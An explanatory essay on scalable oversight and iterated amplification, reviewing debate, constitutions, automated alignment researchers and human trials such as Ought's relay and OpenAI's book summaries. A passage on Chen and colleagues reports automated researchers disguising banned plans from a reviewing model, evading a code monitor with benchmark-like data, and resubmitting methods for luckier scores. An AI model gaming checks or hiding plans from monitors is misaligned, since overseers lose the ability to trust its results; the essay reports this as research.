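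Recent methods use models for more of H's work. In recursive language models, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, the model calls itself on parts of a task. A long document stays in a file that the model can search with code. To assess the bakery's contract, the model might divide the file into sections, send each section to a fresh copy of itself, and write a verdict from the replies. The file works much like Ought's pointers, since no copy has to read the whole text. A person asks the original question and decides whether to accept the final answer, but doesn't choose the subquestions or weigh the replies. The basic method also leaves out distillation, so it makes one model more useful for a task without training a successor.

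Google DeepMind keeps a person as the judge. It uses the term "amplified oversight" for methods that turn a question too hard for people to supervise into questions they can probably handle. In one of these methods, a form of debate, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to the judge.

If people are biased even about fairly simple questions, DeepMind would consider building a model of their biases and correcting their verdicts automatically. This would help with systematic errors, but someone would have to decide which verdicts count as errors. A judge who keeps marking down investments in tobacco may be biased or may be acting on her values, and her verdicts would look the same either way.

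Judging every action of a widely used system would take far too many people, so AI would have to do much of the judging. Some suggest using the previous generation of AI, which developers have already aligned, to judge the next. Critics reply that no current model is fully aligned, and that a new model will be no better aligned than its judge. Defenders answer that the new model could be better aligned, because a stronger model can find more of the situations in which a system misbehaves, and developers can then train on them. Both effects are possible, and we can't tell from argument alone which is larger.

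### Automated researchers

Anthropic has gone further by using models to improve other models' behaviour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces problems such as sycophancy and political bias "with minimal human intervention". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether language models could help align themselves. The most detailed test so far was published in August 2026.

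In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Five copies worked on each problem. Each copy read a survey of earlier research and the other copies' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before testing it. A monitoring model checked the code. The copy then trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and started a new session, with only a file of notes as a record of what it had tried.

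This closely resembles Ought's system of short shifts, notes and shared workspaces, but without the people. Sharing seemed to help. In one comparison on sycophancy, a team whose members could read one another's results closed 23.3 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while a team whose members couldn't closed 17.1 percent. The researchers ran each condition only once, so they call the result suggestive.

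The researchers also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, giving each person up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the models closed 85 percent of the gap and the people 20 percent. The comparison is uneven, because the people had one attempt and saw no results, while the models' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. In a separate test that is more relevant to H's role, the researchers gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

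People still chose the problems and the benchmarks. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 answers from models. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people decide what to measure, models search for methods, and people refine the best ones. They chose problems with measurable results partly for safety, since here "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides" whether a method works. This wording overstates the difference between benchmark and human judgment, because fallible people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers. In a retitled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) refer more cautiously to pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations.

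The choice of threshold also mattered. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Scores for following instructions still fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Someone who cared more about a model's ability to follow instructions might have used a larger test and rejected some of the winners.

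One experiment by Chen and colleagues partly resembles a round of amplification. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, against 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet was improving a score that other models calculated from written instructions, and iterated amplification is for tasks where no such score exists. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

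Audits can also miss serious problems. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its pre-release testing did not warn of misalignment as severe as what it later found. It has since added tests for this behaviour, so an automated researcher could now work on it. Before the incidents, neither people nor models had a test result to improve.

### Does a model with written principles amount to a rulebook?

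Both OpenAI and Anthropic train models on written principles. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, people write safety rules, and a model reasons about how those rules apply to a request before it answers. A second model, which is also given the rules, scores the answers. The developers then remove the rules from the requests and train the first model on the best answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. People write the rules but don't have to label each answer.

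Anthropic calls its principles for Claude a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains its reasons and asks the model to use judgement. Claude models use the constitution to help write and rank training answers. People write the constitution, decide when to revise it, and choose much of what the model trains on.

This looks like the rulebook version of H, which *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes as a team that writes a manual and a worker, Bob, who applies it. The two are alike in one respect: the important choices are made in advance, and the public can read and criticise them, which nobody can do with one careful person's private judgement.

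But the manual was meant to leave Bob little to decide, whereas written principles leave a model a great deal to decide. Suppose one principle is "Tell the customer about any serious risk." The model has to judge whether ten days' notice from a supplier is a serious risk for a bakery. It may learn to call fewer risks serious if its training rewarded short answers, or to mention everything if its training punished omissions. Two companies could train models on identical principles and get different advice, and reading the principles would not show them why.

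Chen and colleagues' experiment shows how much even short, strict rules depend on interpretation. The monitoring model could approve only methods that used no benchmark data "in any form". In 10 of the 1,601 attempts, an automated researcher created new data in the format of a benchmark while trying to get past the monitor. In 8 attempts, it tried to disguise a banned plan from the model that reviewed proposals. One such plan was to copy a feature of a sycophancy benchmark, vary the wording, and defend the result as a "generic pressure pattern". Whether data like this breaks the rule depends on how broadly one reads "in any form". A later check, also by a model, counted these attempts among 39 cases of cheating, most of which were resubmissions of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

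Claude Opus 4.8 both interpreted the rule and proposed the methods, so a blind spot about what the rule means would affect both, as well as the later check. Chen and colleagues add that their automated researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Reading so little also protected Bob from attacks, whereas a model judge usually reads the whole answer, including anything in it that might mislead it. Bob also brought an ordinary person's understanding of words like "serious" from outside the project. A model's understanding of these words is shaped by the developers' training, and the developers may use an earlier model's interpretations to train the next one.

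If that interpretation is wrong, rewriting the principles may not help, because the same model will read the new version. Developers can correct the interpretation with examples, but only after a person notices the mistake. When models write the answers, score them and check the scores, a person will notice only if she reads some of the cases herself.

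## What experiments with people and with models have shown

A recursive scheme can work only if someone who has little time, and who sees only a small piece of the problem and other people's answers, can still contribute something useful. Researchers can test this without advanced AI by putting people in H's place and counting how often the group gets the right answer. Several teams have done so since 2018, but the trials are small, and hardly any two of them gave H the same job.

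### Programmers in ten-minute shifts

From September to November 2018, Ought tried out a relay in which programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both some mathematics and a working program. One problem is to count the different sums of positive whole numbers that make one hundred. Each player had ten minutes with a shared page of notes and a shared program, then handed both to someone who had never seen the work. Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's coauthors on the 2018 paper, had suggested the game.

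The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Ought estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, and it had expected the relay to be much slower. Many chains stopped before they had enough time to succeed, so the low solve rate isn't clear evidence that the relay failed. Ought didn't have comparable players solve the same problems alone, so nobody knows how large the slowdown was.

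The chains' failures are more informative. Some players opened a ten-page document that listed everything their predecessors had tried but no clear next step, and one needed the whole ten minutes to read it. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a single wrong line of code survived to the end because nobody could find the mistake in one shift.

Players improvised remedies, such as using brackets and crossed-out text to mark what a newcomer could skip. Some gave up their shifts to tidy the notes and list next steps. One player remembered making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That job didn't require understanding the whole problem, whereas finding a bug usually did.

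Relay tested H as a chain of different people connected by notes. It didn't test the tree, because any player could look at the whole problem and, as Ought (2018) explained, Relay did not make people work through recursive questions and answers as Ought's other program, Mosaic, did. The players were also beginners, and Ought thought they might improve at dividing the work with practice.

### Judges who see one step of an argument

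*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment closer to the tree structure of iterated amplification. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. She supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Other people, who hadn't read the review, then judged single steps. Some saw a subclaim and its quotations. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and judged how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

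Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Without evidence, participants could not tell true claims from false ones. With the full arguments, the group accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, so it was right 69 percent of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 percent of the time. Simpler arguments, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, reached 65 percent, which is too close to 69 to show that the extra level in the full arguments helped.

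Even these modest figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose its scoring rules after seeing the data. At least four people judged each step, and they often gave very different percentages. Ought could use the average, the lowest estimate or something in between, and it could also choose how high a step had to score to pass. The most accurate rule for the full arguments relied almost entirely on the most doubtful judge. Under two other rules, accuracy was 59 and 55 percent.

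Many mistakes came from what the judges couldn't see. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers. In the review they were clearly immature adults (one was a college graduate), but that information was scattered over several paragraphs, and the second expert couldn't find a short quotation that conveyed it.

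In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims established that the film was political and that he was excited to see it spread, but not that its politics was the reason. The judges didn't notice the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out either, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals, and a quotation can't show that evidence is missing.

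This is evidence about people who check pieces of reasoning that somebody else has prepared. The judges didn't split the reasoning themselves and had no assistants. The experts who split it had read the whole review, worked for Ought and knew the purpose of the experiment. A judge could also see up to about 600 characters, or roughly a hundred words, which is several times more than a low-bandwidth overseer would see.

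### Labellers who never read the book

A year later, OpenAI used people in a setup much more like the training loop. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. At every level, human labellers either wrote a summary or picked the better of two by the model. They judged summaries only against the text the model had been given at that level, so they could train it on a novel without reading the whole book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than fifty times as much per example.

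The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were not in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored a 6 and more than 15 percent scored a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received. But on average its summaries were significantly worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

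Summaries of whole books also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated from one level to the next. For example, in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A labeller at the next level compares the new summary with the summaries below it, so even a careful one would mark down a version that left out the proposal, which would train the model to repeat the mistake. She can trace the claim down to the original passage, but nothing at her level gives her a reason to doubt it.

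Wu and colleagues describe a second kind of loss. Resentment between two characters may build through dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the remarks are gone by the time anyone looks at the book as a whole. The bakery's reader could lose a pattern in the same way if every section of a contract leans slightly towards the supplier but all six are reported as "ordinary".

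More training at the upper levels didn't help as the researchers had hoped. Models trained on only the first small part of each tree did about as well on whole books as models trained on all of it, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before. One possible cause is that each new model changes the summaries it later has to read, so its inputs keep differing from its training examples. In iterated amplification, each new model also changes the inputs it later receives.

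The project also produced some evidence on whether a model should be trained to copy H or to get her approval. Labellers took a third as long to compare two summaries as to write one. In a smaller test on single passages, a model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries. With half as much data, the two methods did about equally well, so copying H was as good a way to start, but training on her approval was more useful later.

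The experiment left out two parts of the scheme. A program decided how to split every book, so the labellers judged results but did not decide what to ask. The researchers also never trained a model to summarise a book in a single step, which would have been the distillation.

### Developers who write the procedure

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe question-answering programs they built for Elicit, Ought's research assistant. A human developer writes the procedure and a model carries it out. Suppose the question is which placebo a medical trial used. The developer starts with two steps, in which the model finds the most relevant section of the paper and then answers from it. She runs the program on papers whose answers she knows and traces each wrong answer to the step that failed. If the model keeps finding the wrong section, she splits that step,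 perhaps by having the model list the experiments and then ask about each one. She repeats this until the program is good enough or she runs out of time.

On papers the developers had set aside for testing, dividing the work further raised the programs' accuracy from 25 to 65 percent on questions about placebos, from 53 to 70 percent on whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38 to 69 percent on questions about language-processing research.

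These are the best results for decomposition in any of the trials, and they come from the rulebook version of H. But the developer could improve her rules only because she always had the correct answer to compare with. Alice's team, writing a manual for questions that nobody can answer, would not know which steps had failed. Reppert and colleagues add that their programs helped mostly by letting the model use long texts better. Models have since become much better at this, so some of the gain may have disappeared.

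They also report other researchers' finding that a model got about 40 percent of questions wrong even when it had answered every subquestion correctly. In amplification, H's main job is to combine subanswers into an answer, and a model that takes her place may be worst at this.

Errors pile up even in a task with perfectly clear rules. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 work through nested arithmetic one step at a time:

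| Levels of nesting | Correct, step by step | Correct, in one go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Splitting the problem made the model several times more accurate, but it was still wrong five times in six at the third level. Current models would do far better on the arithmetic, but any worker who is right two times in three needs error checking before a deep tree is worth building.

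### Arguments that nobody can fault

Debate relies on each debater to expose the false steps in the other's argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how this can fail when a dishonest debater uses what they called an obfuscated argument. The debater splits a false case into many steps so that neither side can tell which step is wrong.

Suppose the question is whether the bakery's supplier can pay its debts. The first debater says it can, and supports this with 200 entries from its accounts, all of which have to be right. The second debater has good reason to believe that the supplier is nearly bankrupt, so she knows that at least one entry is false, but when the judge asks her which, she can only guess. The judge checks the entry she picks and finds nothing wrong, and the first debater wins. She could protest that an argument with 200 steps is bound to contain a mistake,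 but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument of the same length.

Ought's rule of accepting a claim when every step looks likely would fail here too. If each entry independently has a 99.5 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. A judge who reasonably accepts each entry therefore accepts a conclusion that is probably false. The same problem affects debate and any other tree in which H trusts answers because she can't find fault with the pieces.

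In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed an answer called prover-estimator debate. The prover splits her claim into parts, as before. Her opponent, the estimator, gives each part a probability instead of having to find the false one. The prover may then choose a part and argue that his number is too high or too low. In the supplier's case, he can put 99.5 percent on every entry. The prover doesn't know which entry is false, so she has no reliable way to show that any of his numbers is wrong. Together, the numbers imply that her case is weak.

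With this method, an honest prover whose argument has 200 necessary steps may lose in the same way, because she can't easily show that 99.5 percent should have been 100. She has to find an argument whose conclusion survives small changes in the estimates, such as one based on several separate signs that the supplier is solvent. Some true claims may have no such argument. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) therefore describes the work as an analysis of the conditions under which recursive debate stays sound. The result is theoretical and provides little evidence about how real people would judge such debates.

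### People with help from models

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test oversight before any model outperforms everyone. Researchers choose a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get good answers from the model without consulting the experts, whose answers the researchers use only for grading. She called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

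Sam Bowman and colleagues ran a simple oversight experiment in 2022. Non-experts answered exam questions on many subjects, and had five minutes to answer questions about short stories that would take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could chat with a language model while answering. The model alone did much better than unaided people, and people with the model did substantially better than either, though they fell short of estimates for experts. Participants using the model learned to break hard questions into smaller ones and to press it for facts. They also accepted false statements that it made confidently, and it sometimes changed its answer when they wrongly disagreed with it.

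In the same year, OpenAI also reported that people who read a model's critiques of a summary found about 50 percent more flaws in it than people who worked without critiques.

This is the best evidence that assistants help a person judge, which every recursive scheme assumes. It covers a single round, with a real person throughout and one fairly weak model. Recchia and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink as models become more knowledgeable than the people checking them.

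More recent work measures how fast oversight weakens as that gap grows, but with models in both roles. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and gives each player a chess-style rating. A player's rating in a given game rises with its general ability, except when it is too weak to play at all or so strong that more ability no longer helps. The study fitted this relationship for four games, including debate, the social deduction game Mafia and a contest over hidden flaws in code.

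It then considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker for the next. A made-up example shows the trade-off. Under the usual rating formula, a player who is d points behind wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage because overseeing is easier than escaping oversight, and developers want a model 800 points stronger than the one they trust. If they make one jump, the overseer is still 400 points behind after counting that advantage, and oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time. With two jumps of 400, each contest is even, so the overseers win both 25 percent of the time. Four jumps of 200 all succeed 33 percent of the time, but eight jumps of 100 all succeed only 27 percent of the time, because there are more chances to fail. Engels calculates the best number of jumps for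 cases like this. More jumps are not always safer, and even with the best number, oversight may be likely to fail.

A person might do no more in such a chain than vouch for the first model.

There is even less evidence from practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as these in production. It also identifies no research on how people could keep up with very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated researchers. Companies may do more than they publish, but outsiders can't learn from unpublished work.

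### The argument from real companies

One critic thinks these experiments were hardly necessary. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and says that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people already knows how it would turn out.

He argues that real bureaucracies work badly because few people are good at dividing up a problem and keeping the pieces consistent, even though most people in them are decent and want to help. He took Ought's relay as confirmation, since a participant had told him that players mostly spent their shifts catching up and repeating one another's work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

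He also made a prediction about sandwiching, using the example of a contract. A business owner knows what she wants from the contract, and a lawyer knows the law. He expects an owner who is also a lawyer to end up with a much better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together. If there were a general way to combine one person's wishes with another's expertise, somebody would have found it by now, since people have had centuries to look and a great deal of money to gain.

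An engineer who agreed with him described design teams of about ten people. They had to explain things to one another constantly, because a problem with a laser might be easiest to solve by changing the software, and only someone who understood both would see that. The engineer was sure that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have wrecked the project.

Dai, who does not support HCH, thought the argument relied too heavily on existing institutions. Economists attribute most of the waste in companies to people's differing interests, such as managers wanting credit or bigger budgets for their departments. Copies of one person share their interests, and in HCH their labour is free, so they could devote as much of it to coordination as they liked. He asked why shared goals and unlimited labour would not be enough.

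The critic answered that getting information would still take effort. He had worked at start-ups where about twenty people broadly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described his shared house, where residents spent hours every week early in the pandemic negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could take any risk if they paid the others one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Everyone had been honest from the start, but the price saved them time because nobody had to work out how much an outing mattered to somebody else.

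Relay helps to separate the two explanations. Its players were volunteers with a common goal and nothing to gain from office politics, yet they still lost much of their time to one another's notes. That supports the critic against the view that conflicting interests are the main obstacle. But labour in the relay was scarce. Each problem got about seven shifts on average, so players could hardly devote five of them to better notes, whereas HCH could devote five million. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they pay for each of H's hours and for the computing power each assistant uses.

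Another defender had predicted the poor result before anyone played. He guessed that one hard problem about cube numbers would take a relay more than 250 hours, or 1,500 shifts. He was still hopeful about amplification, partly because every worker in it is the same model. Developers could work out an elaborate method of dividing tasks once and have every copy follow it, while a company has to train each employee. The critic accepted this but replied that if so much depends on the method, proposals should make it central and researchers should be testing it on people now. He knew of nobody doing so apart from Ought.

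The critic was less impressed by the defender's argument about size. After 100 rounds with two subquestions each, the model stands in for about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, and the defender expected a group so much larger than any real organisation to have quite different strategies available. The critic replied that real bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow. Neither side has evidence about groups of that size.

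Companies are good evidence about H as an organisation of different people with little time, and the results of Ought's two trials are consistent with it. Companies are weaker evidence about H as a tree of copies. The contract example also supports the critic's argument less than the critic suggests, because Bowman's participants did better with the model than either did alone. But the critic's prediction about whether they could match an expert has held up so far.

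### Versions of H without a trial

None of these experiments limited a person to reading two or seven words, as low-bandwidth oversight would, or had people carry out meta-execution. The case for restricting what the person reads therefore still rests on Christiano's and Saunders's reasoning, with some indirect support from the finding that shorter, slower messages made an AI less persuasive.

Nobody in the trials tried to corrupt the workers. Ought's second expert was there to help the judges, and the Project Euler puzzles involved no adversary. Failures came from missing context, long notes and honest mistakes. Security amplification is meant to protect against attempts to corrupt the workers, so these results neither support nor undermine it.

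The full loop has also never run with a person as H. The 2018 experiments ran it with a hand-written algorithm as H, and the book project used people but had no distillation and didn't let them choose the subquestions. A proper trial would need a person who decides what to ask, a model that learns from her, and enough rounds to see whether her way of judging is preserved. It would be expensive, though less so than in 2018, because a language model can now start as a useful assistant and H wouldn't have to spend the early rounds ignoring it.

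Such a trial would also need a different kind of measurement. Ought counted correct answers, and Wu and colleagues asked readers how good a summary was. Neither trained two models on two different people to see whether the models' values differed, or asked H after several rounds whether she still agreed with what the model had learned from her. Those tests don't matter for a puzzle about prime numbers, but their results are most of what the bakery's owner would want to know, because M₂ learns what "fair" means in the contract from one reader's verdicts.
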